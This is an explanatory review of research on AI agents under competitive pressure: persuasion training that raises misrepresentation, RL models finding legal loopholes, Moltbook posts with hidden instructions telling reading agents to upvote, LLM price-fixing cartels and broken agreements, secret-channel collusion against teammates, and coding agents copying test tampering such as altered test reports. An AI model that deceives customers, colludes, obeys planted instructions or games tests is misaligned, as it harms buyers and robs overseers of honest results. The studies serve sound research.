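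El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items in each contest and used GPT-4o to check the messages for misconduct. The table shows the results of text feedback. The third column shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Contest | Model | Contests won | Misconduct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
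| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Unsupported figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A social media post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78. After training, both models also used more populist language in the elections and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often on social media. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained fewer unsupported figures.

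### How an audience's choice rewards false text

Training on winning pitches can make a model lie more often, even though nobody in these contests rewarded lying itself. Suppose 10% of a model's pitches contain a false detail, and a pitch with one beats an honest pitch 60% of the time. If the model writes two pitches for each product, both are false 1% of the time and exactly one is false 18% of the time. False pitches then make up 1% + 0.6 × 18% = 11.8% of the winners the model learns from, so it will produce false details slightly more often.

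More generally, if p is the share of false pitches and w is the chance that a false pitch beats an honest one, the share among the winners is

p′ = p + (2w − 1)p(1 − p).

The share of false pitches rises whenever w is above one half. If the model copied the winners perfectly, ten rounds would raise the share from 10% to 43%. El and Zou made only one pass through their training data.

The instruction to be truthful doesn't prevent this, because it has no part in choosing the winner. The characters compare the two pitches without seeing the original product description. They may like specific details rather than false claims in particular, but if the description gives few details, the model can add more only by inventing them. El and Zou's evidence for this mechanism is indirect, mainly that misconduct and win rates rose together.

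### How large the effect is

El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the first comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. For elections, the summary combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in misconduct. The percentages are also relative, which makes small changes look large. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from about 23 to about 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024.

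The measures of misconduct are fairly crude. El and Zou define disinformation as any figure that isn't in the source, so an invented quotation wouldn't count. When they replaced the characters' biographies with demographic details such as age and income, training still increased misrepresentation and populism. But on average, it had no effect on unsupported figures in elections and slightly reduced encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

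The improvement in persuasion carried over to people. In a test with 38 human participants, the trained version of Llama won 520 of 925 choices between sales pitches, or 56.2%, almost the same share as with the simulated customers. Like the simulated customers, these participants judged only the text. Real buyers can look up a product or return it, which might make false claims less profitable.

Competition can make harm to customers persist after sellers have stopped benefiting from it. When El and Zou compared Llama's two trained versions, the text-feedback version won 50.5% of sales contests, so neither had much of an advantage. Both misrepresented products slightly more often than the untrained model. Yet a seller that switched back to the untrained model would win only about 44% of contests against the text-feedback version. Customers would be better off if both sellers switched back.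 This differs from price fixing, where the problem is too little competition.

El and Zou's warning of a "race to the bottom" is an extrapolation, because they didn't train rival sellers against each other over many rounds. Their sellers also faced no social penalties, whereas Ye and Steinhardt later used the same products in a marketing contest where agents could report one another. Some outside restraint already exists for elections. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini in the same way, OpenAI's service blocked the election task but allowed the other two.

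### Keeping to the letter of the rules

Laws and contracts also reward some outcomes and penalise others, and they can have loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning would lead a model to find these loopholes. They built 72 simulated systems of rules. They based 32 of them on real rules with loopholes that people had discovered and institutions had later closed, and removed those corrections to see whether a model would find the same loopholes.

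The model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan. Its instructions never mention loopholes. A second model identifies the actions in the plan, simulates the result and scores it. Training then reinforces the highest-scoring plans. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule to close it, and the model tries again.

In one case, a traveller gets 50 points for arriving and 1 point for every dollar saved. If a flight to Denver costs $300 but a flight to Salt Lake City with a stop in Denver costs $220, a traveller who buys the second ticket and gets off in Denver scores 130 points instead of 50. The trained model proposed this trick, known as hidden-city ticketing. It also advised taking only carry-on luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final destination, and not linking the booking to a frequent-flyer account, which looks more like avoiding detection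 than obeying the rules.

After training, the main model found 61% of the loopholes that institutions had closed in the 32 historical cases, and 91% of the strategies it found matched one of those loopholes. Four other models found between 46% and 52%. But the main model found 54% without training when it had the same number of attempts. These loopholes were already public, so some may have appeared in its pretraining data. In the 20 cases set in invented worlds, the main model did better with repeated attempts and no training, finding 61% compared with 52% after training.

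When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring system by as much as 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found almost as many. A likely reason is that larger penalties don't affect a plan that breaks no rule. Closing loopholes one at a time didn't stop the model either. In five cases that ran for 100 rounds, it kept finding more, often by adapting the same trick to the wording of the new rule.

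The models often refused when Liu and colleagues asked them directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximise a score. When the main model reviewed its own strategies, it recognised only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. Liu and colleagues suggest using such models to test rules before they take effect, with human experts checking the results.

Liu and colleagues trained one model at a time against a simulated institution, so their results can't show whether a group of models would find more loopholes or whether its members would restrain one another.

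### Winning votes on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents can post, comment and vote, and each has a running score, called karma, of the approval it has received. Many agents visit by following a checklist they download from the site every 30 minutes.

In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) examined 19,802 posts from three days in late January and found 506 with embedded instructions meant to manipulate any agent that read them. One account posted almost the same thing 60 times, with a hidden request for agents to upvote the post and the command for doing so. Another account, "crabkarmabot", left 166 comments, which Riegler and Gautam describe as automated karma farming.

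The most popular post had 315,446 upvotes. Riegler and Gautam couldn't tell whether such totals came from genuine interest, vote manipulation or both. They counted attempts at manipulation but not how many agents obeyed the hidden instructions.

Ye and Steinhardt cite this work as evidence that agents post manipulative content to win upvotes. The posts contained requests for votes, but a person may have written the posts or told an agent to write them. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler himself describes people manipulating the bots as well as bots manipulating one another.

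Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use timing to distinguish autonomous agents from human-influenced ones. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, whereas one prompted by a person should post irregularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by the average gap, and classified agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

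Irregular timing isn't a reliable sign of a person, though. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. Counting both posts and comments, they found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end. These agents typically acted again within four minutes, and many did so within one, which suggests automated scripts that work in bursts.

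Scripts distorted the data. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in his sample, nearly all of them on a single day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests central control. A separate set of 118 identical posts offered "Karma for Karma". *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes clusters of puppet accounts that promoted cryptocurrency tokens and probably belonged to a few operators.

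### Do votes change what agents do?

Studies of Moltbook disagree about whether agents respond to approval. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *MoltNet* that agents, especially those with high karma, posted more after their most popular post, and that their later posts drifted further from the interests in their profiles. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) conclude in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that agents ignored the community's feedback.

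Feng and colleagues calculated what share of an agent's posts came after its most popular one, but this share can be high even if votes didn't influence the agent. If an agent's third post out of ten is its most popular, the share is 70%. More than half of the posts in their data were automated messages for creating tokens, and most of those appeared on 9 February. An agent that had a popular post in January and posted these messages in February would seem to have responded to votes.

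Instructions had a clearer effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared agents' behaviour before and after changes to Moltbook's instruction files. Agents mostly ignored general advice to upvote good posts until voting became an explicit step in the checklist, but limits that the software enforced changed their behaviour at once. Losing karma may not deter an agent if looking at its karma isn't a step in its checklist.

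El and Zou compared the same model on the same products before and after training, which makes training the likely cause of the differences. But their audience was artificial, so the results don't show how much real advertising agents mislead customers. Moltbook had real operators, some with money at stake, and people or agents there tried to farm votes without any researcher setting up a contest. However, so much changed at once that it is hard to tell what caused any one agent's behaviour.

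A randomised experiment on a live platform could combine these strengths. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite such an experiment on a human platform, in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. On Moltbook, researchers could give random posts an extra upvote and see whether the accounts that wrote them then posted more often, or wrote more posts like the upvoted ones. The researchers would still need to know which accounts people were controlling.

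### Karma is also a proxy

Reputation can restrain agents only if good conduct is the easiest way to earn it, and on Moltbook it wasn't. Li reports that the security company Wiz traced the site's 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts. That is an average of 88 agents per account, and so potentially 88 votes, while the average post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data received only 2.4 upvotes. The agent with the most karma had 235,000 points but only four posts. Votes had little to do with what an agent wrote, or even with the length of its posts.

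Other reputation systems for agents may have similar problems. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines one that runs on several blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. On one of them, just 76 reviewers had submitted an average of 387 ratings each. For agents registered on more than one blockchain, scores on different blockchains were not significantly correlated, so an agent's reputation on one was of little use for predicting its reputation on another.

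*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) compares the karma of 5,000 of Moltbook's most active commenters with a language model's ratings of their comments. The two had almost no correlation, though the ratings are also a proxy. The median karma was 117 among the agents with the worst ratings and 116 among those with the best. Excluding every agent with less than 116 karma would remove about half of each group.

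## Experiments on collusion

El and Zou's sellers competed through what they told customers. Price competition lowers prices and sellers' profits, so selling agents scored on profit can raise their scores by colluding to avoid it.

### What undercutting and a price floor earn

Suppose three sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 wholesale. Every day, 90 customers buy from the cheapest seller, as long as the price is at most 16. Sellers tied for the lowest price share the customers equally. If all three charge 16, each earns 30 × 6 = 180. A seller that cuts its price to 15.99 gets all the customers and earns 90 × 5.99 = 539.10. The others then have the same reason to undercut, and this continues until the price reaches 10.01, where each seller earns 0.30 and a further cut would earn nothing.

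Suppose the sellers agree on a price floor of 14. Each earns 120 a day, and customers pay 3.99 more than they would under competition. Each seller is still tempted to cheat, because charging 13.99 would earn it 359.10 that day. The threat of a price war can remove this temptation if the others would respond to any cut by charging 10.01 forever. By the repeated-game condition, the floor can then hold as long as each seller values the next day's profit at least two-thirds as much as the present day's. With eight sellers, each has a smaller share of the market, so the fraction has to be at least seven-eighths.

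The threat of a price war can therefore keep a cartel together, just as the fear of losing each other's trust could for the two roofing firms. In both cases, a seller is penalized for giving customers a better deal.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that fairly simple programs can arrive at such an arrangement by trial and error. Their main experiment had two sellers, each using a method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each situation s, meaning the recent prices, and each action a, meaning the price to charge next. The entry estimates how much profit that action will bring in the long run. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

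new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on the next round. Suppose the old estimate is 100, the profit is 20 and the best estimate for the next situation is also 100. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate is 90 + 0.1 × (20 + 95) = 101.5. The program usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random.

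The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level, the price a single owner of both firms would charge. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old price. They exchanged no messages and had no instructions to collude. Collusion was weaker but still substantial with three or four sellers. The main practical obstacle was that learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds.

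Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices alone don't prove collusion, which also requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives sellers a reason to keep prices high. They cite earlier research in which programs with no memory of past actions restricted output even more than programs with memory. A program without memory can't punish anyone, so its prices may be high only because it failed to learn the best strategy.

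Language models don't need a long learning period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or price wars.

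Prices still ended up above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on the exact wording of the prompt. In 21 runs, the prompt included a warning not to undermine profitability, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. In another 21, it included a reminder that a lower price usually leads to more sales, and prices were lower but still above the competitive level. A shopkeeper could easily write either sentence without intending to fix prices. GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked it directly whether it would lead a user into collusion.

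### Newer models and mixed markets

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the prompt that had led to higher prices. The tendency to set high prices remained after two years of progress in models, with an average price of 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

Every seller in that experiment ran on the same model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets of four sellers that ran on the same model or on different ones. He used the cheapest model from each of four developers, with reasoning set as low as possible, and ran each kind of market 20 times for 200 rounds. The agents couldn't communicate. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. To measure collusion, Lee calculated how much of the extra profit from a perfect cartel the sellers captured:

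(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

| Sellers | Average price | Share of the extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| 4 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| 4 DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| 4 GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% |
| 2 Gemini and 2 Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| 2 Gemini and 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| 2 Claude and 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
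| 1 of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The figure for GPT-5 nano is negative because its agents' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. Someone who looked only at profits would mistake this market for a competitive one.

Mixed markets were slightly less collusive than same-model markets on average, but the difference was too small to be reliable. Which models were in the market mattered more than whether they were mixed. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and markets with two Gemini and two Claude or DeepSeek sellers tended to settle at high prices. The ranking will soon be out of date, and the effects of particular mixtures are mostly uncertain after correction for multiple comparisons.

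Some evidence from real markets is consistent with this, though it concerns older software. Lee cites research on German petrol stations which found that, in places with two stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had.

### Cartels by message

Private messages make collusion much easier to recognise. In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. One agent had warned in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

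Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran this game or how often the agents colluded. Other tests suggest models from other developers collude too. According to *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, every model tested in eight-round auctions used messages to agree on price floors and enforce them, without any suggestion in the prompt.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, each agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, buying stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. Agents can email, trade with and pay their rivals. Inc. reports that in an early case, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel with agents running on other models. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations,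 Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

These cartels sometimes broke down. In July, three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026). It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in this contest, Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200, but a single contest can't show whether breaking agreements increased profits.

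The agents in that contest knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which models they were. They could still recognise a rival by name from one day to the next. Their scores depended only on their final bank balance, and the standard Vending-Bench instructions tell agents to do whatever it takes to increase it. The cartels therefore show what models do under strong pressure to make money, but not how often an ordinary shop's agent would fix prices.

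Training also seems to affect collusion. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that Anthropic dropped a part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and resistance to hostile agents, after finding that it had contributed to misbehaviour. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models. Anthropic also trained Opus 4.8 to follow its written principles, so the improvement may have had more than one cause. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the model's safety documentation, found that the model did worse in adversarial situations and suggested the missing training as the likely reason.

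When Opus 4.8 declined to fix prices, it cited the possible consequences rather than the ethics. If that was its real reason, the same model might join a cartel if it expected no penalty.

### Collusion inside a team

Agents can also collude against their own team. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, tested this with tasks such as assigning software jobs, scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies between hospitals. They set up each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which every agent controls some of the choices and the team's score is a sum of parts that each depend on one or more of those choices:

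F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

Here x is the full set of choices. In the software task, for instance, each agent picks one job. The team gains points for finished and important jobs, and loses points when agents pick jobs that don't suit their skills or two agents pick the same job.

Because the best possible score is known, Nakamura and colleagues can measure the harm as regret, or F(x*) − F(x), where x* is the best set of choices. If a team could have scored 40 and scores 32, its regret is 8. They also calculate each agent's regret, which is the number of points it could have gained by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. If two colluders could each have gained 1 point and the other two agents 5 points each, the advantage is 4.

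The main experiment gave two agents a secret channel and compared them with a team that had only a public channel. In one version, the two agents kept their ordinary cooperative instructions. In the other, they were told to maximise their own combined reward. GPT-5.4 read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many of the 19 models changed in each way.

| Change after adding a secret channel | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to favour the pair |
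|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| The collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues describe the result under ordinary instructions as unprompted collusion, but the count of 11 is weak evidence for this. If the channel made no difference and each model was equally likely to move either way, 11 or more models would show a rise about a third of the time, and 15 or more only about 1% of the time. A secret channel also lets agents exchange more information, which could help the pair even if they weren't colluding. In one sample message from the secret channel, an agent named the job it wanted and suggested that the two avoid duplicating work. A good teammate would do the same, though the message would have been more useful on the public channel.

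Agents' talk of collusion was a poor predictor of their actions. Some agents planned to collude but then made choices that didn't favour the pair, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Under instructions to favour the pair, 15 of the 19 models showed a higher advantage and 15 showed a higher rating, so at least 11 showed both. But models with larger rises in the rating didn't tend to have larger rises in advantage (the correlation was −0.14 under these instructions and −0.24 under ordinary ones). An owner who only read messages could therefore punish agents for plans they never carried out and miss a pair that quietly took the best jobs.

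Colluders can also fail to coordinate. When they used false authority or offered favours to influence others, both colluders sometimes went for the same attractive job and ended up worse off than if they hadn't tried to persuade anyone. Power helped colluders more reliably than persuasion did. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more often than coalitions of department agents. Nakamura and colleagues found that monitoring the secret channel and checking agents' claims before others acted on them both reduced collusion.

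A long-term reputation was of little use to these coalitions, because each task involved a few rounds of messages and then a single set of choices. The OpenAI agents on the unapproved message board also began to cooperate without a plan from their owners.

### Why agents keep prices high

In theory, sellers keep prices high because they will meet again and fear retaliation. Anthropic's agents matched prices with no private channel and no reputation that would outlast the game. This can still fit the theory if the game has many rounds, because sellers can retaliate in later rounds. They don't need to know who cut the price, because they can start a price war whenever a low price appears, and a seller that cheats and returns under a new name still has to sell at the lower price.

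The incentives in Lee's market fit this explanation. A seller that cuts its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for one round, but earns only 0.08 a round afterwards if a permanent price war follows. In that case, the cut is a bad choice if the seller weights the next round's profit at more than (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08), or about 54%, of the current round's. Lee's agents were told to maximise long-run profit in a game of unknown length, so they had good reason to hold their prices.

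The agents' behaviour fits cartel theory less well, because they often left undercutting unpunished. During the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini agents lowered their prices after about half of new undercuts, but later they did so only about a fifth of the time. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek agents charged 1.79 on average and the Gemini agents 1.85. That six-cent gap gave the DeepSeek agents the larger share of the profit, and the Gemini agents mostly let it continue. Early retaliation may still have discouraged larger cuts.

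An instruction to prefer earlier profits also had no visible effect. Such a preference should weaken a cartel by reducing the value of future cooperation, and it has done so in experiments with people. When Fish and colleagues added the instruction to the prompt that produced lower prices, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without it. The instruction was vague, so it may not have made the agents discount future profits enough to matter. Still, the agents don't seem to have set prices by calculating the value of future rounds.

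Anthropic's explanation is that copies of a model act alike, so competition disappears. Suppose each of the three sellers in the opening example assumes that the others will charge the same price it does. Each will then choose a price of 16, which earns it a profit of 180, over 10.01, which earns it 0.30, even without the threat of a price war. Identical opening prices also make it easier to settle on a common price.

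Similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for collusion, however. Mixed groups formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, and Lee's most collusive market combined two models. Four copies of GPT-5 nano did not settle on a price in any of 20 runs, and in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma, identical agents all defected. Copies may coordinate easily, but something else has to lead them to a high price.

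The agents' worries about price wars could come from business advice in their training text, which often warns against them. Fish and colleagues tested whether such ideas affect prices by rewinding runs to an earlier round and replacing an agent's notes. Adding a sentence about avoiding price wars raised the agent's next price by about 0.04 on average, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. This shows that the worries influenced prices, but not where they came from. Fish and colleagues say that tracing them to particular training documents remains an open problem. They also point out that future models may learn about collusion from court cases and research papers, including this study.

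A learned habit would explain why prices stayed high with so little retaliation, and why some prices benefited neither sellers nor customers. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative arrangement. Under Calvano and colleagues' definition, this was a failure to find the best price, although customers paid more than they would have under a successful cartel.

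Business text and repetition together explain more of the evidence than similarity does. A model may start out reluctant to cut prices and then learn from the early rounds that cuts provoke responses. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving each agent new, randomly chosen rivals every round and telling it so. If prices fell, the threat of retaliation would be the likely reason they had been high. In that case, a marketplace could weaken cartels by hiding sellers' prices from one another, at least where buyers could still compare them. If prices stayed high, hiding prices would probably achieve little, and the remedy would have to be a change to the model's training or instructions.

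## Experiments on how cheating spreads between agents

Agents that share code can learn from one another's work that cheating is tolerated, much as a selling agent can learn from its rivals' prices that nobody expects it to undercut them. Each cheat in the shared files gives the other agents another example. Researchers have tested this by controlling what agents see of one another's work.

### A faulty test and a shared record

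Vaid used programming problems from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which no agent could pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* changes one expected answer in each set of tests, so a correct program always fails, as with the faulty calendar test. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating because the instructions told agents not to alter the tests or write special answers to suit them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

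Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds and gave each team a shared record of the code its members had submitted in the previous round. Software marked code as accepted or rejected based on whether it passed the visible tests. The record was empty in the first round, so the agents had no example to copy, but 133 of 408 (33%) cheated.

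The instructions for teams included a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, and this sentence explains most of the rise. In a later experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence and an empty record, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without the sentence. Knowing how the grading worked greatly increased cheating even though the rule against it hadn't changed, while belonging to a team had little effect.

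In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because each team worked on one problem, and a problem that led one agent to cheat was likely to lead its teammates to cheat as well. Vaid dealt with this by planting cheats in the record and varying their number.

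| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Accepted cheats had a similar effect on every OpenAI model in the experiments and on two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Rejecting the cheat

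Vaid tested whether an owner can stop a cheat from spreading by rejecting it, keeping the planted code the same and changing only what the record said about it. Agents were much less likely to copy a cheat marked as rejected than one marked as accepted, but most still copied it. When the record also said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat's author had been penalised, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

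Those labels came from software, but in another experiment an AI reviewer read the code and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, 59 (34%) also cheated. The experiment had no matching group that saw no cheat, so some of the 59 might have cheated anyway, but 34% is far above the 7% for agents working alone.

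The reviewer let almost no cheats through, but the rejected code was still a problem because other agents could read it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

### Warnings and large networks

Warnings reduced cheating in two experiments. When the record showed a cheat with no label, 54 of 84 agents copied it. That fell to 18 of 84 when an honest teammate posted a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule. A message from the cheat's author recommending the method made no difference. In the other experiment, where the record showed one cheat among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings.

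Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% for an unlabelled one. The warning's position also mattered, since an honest agent's explanation above its own code in the record had almost no effect.

An early warning may also work better against other kinds of influence. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted an agent in a programming team to spread a belief or goal, such as devotion to whales. Some teams abandoned their work for the cause, but a short warning in the initial instructions made agents almost immune.

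Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In every network, one planted agent cheated each round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code, which left 191 free to choose. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

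Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. Vaid tested whether group size was responsible, but almost no agents with an empty record cheated in teams of 7 or of 256. Teammates' failures explained the cheating better. Among agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. Agents can apparently conclude from such failures that honest work won't pass.

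### Does cheating carry over to new work?

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem often cheated on the next, even though the record for the new problem was empty. When both problems were in the same conversation, 70% of these agents cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if the first agent's record had been empty.

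So the effect depended mostly on the text of the earlier conversation. An owner could remove much of the effect by starting each task with a new agent, but would lose any useful experience the old one had. New agents might not help if the owner later trained a model on the accepted work. Vaid didn't test this, but *Countdown-Code* found that a small share of hacks in the training data was enough to teach a model to hack.

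A visible cheat doesn't always spread. When Vaid gave some of the networks a different problem, agents followed the rule in all 3,055 cases, counting each agent once per round. The rise to 30% comes from a single problem, so the next problem an owner tries could give a very different result. Each agent in the networks worked on only one problem, so this didn't test whether individual agents carry a habit from task to task.

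### Agents trained to hack

In most of these experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) instead used cheats that models learned in training. They first trained small open models on invented documents that described ways to tamper with tests and called this tampering misaligned. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing tests that such tampering could fool. One model, based on Qwen, learned to change how the test results were reported. Another, based on Gemma, learned to end the test run before a failure could register.

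Hu and colleagues used these two models as the sources. They showed the sources' passing programs to 14 other models that had no such training, describing the programs as a team's past solutions to other tasks. Each of the 14 models then wrote a program for a new task. The program counted as a hack only if it contained one of the known tricks, passed the ordinary tests and failed a second set of checks that the tricks couldn't fool. The instructions didn't forbid tampering, so this was reward hacking but not strictly cheating. The table gives the share of programs that were hacks.

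| Model | Altered reports, 3 examples | Altered reports, 10 examples | Early ending, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

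A weak model can cause hacking in a much stronger one. Altering the reports spread more easily than ending the tests early, probably because the files it involves look like ordinary test files that any project might reuse. Source models that had only read the documents, or had only undergone the reinforcement learning, caused almost no hacking in others.

Some models that rarely hacked on their first attempt did so when they could revise a failed program after seeing the test results. With ten examples of altered reports, GPT-5.5 produced a hack in 24.9% of the cases where its first attempt had failed.

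Cheating also spread when the models didn't see the code. Hu and colleagues made the Qwen source a planner, and it wrote plans in ordinary language that often told other agents to tamper with the tests. When both planner and coder could revise their work after a failure, Llama 3.3 70B hacked on 40.9% of problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 13.5%. With an unmodified version of the planner, both rates were zero or close to it.

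### When a hack grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues next arranged agents in a chain. The first agent learned from the source, the second saw only the first agent's passing programs, and so on for six steps. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. But on hard tasks, which an agent solved at most half the time without examples, hacking often persisted after the source left, and in some chains it grew.

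Their theorem explains when each happens. Let xₜ be the share of hacks among the passing programs of the agent at step t. The next agent sees k of these programs, picked at random. θ₁ is the chance that it writes a hack when exactly one of the k is a hack, and u₀ is the chance that its program passes when none of them is. If xₜ is small, then

xₜ₊₁ ≈ R xₜ, where R = kθ₁/u₀.

When hacks are rare, the agent sees one with probability of about kxₜ and writes one with probability of about kxₜθ₁. It passes without a hack with probability of about u₀. The share of hacks among the programs it hands on is therefore about kxₜθ₁/u₀. A small share shrinks if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1.

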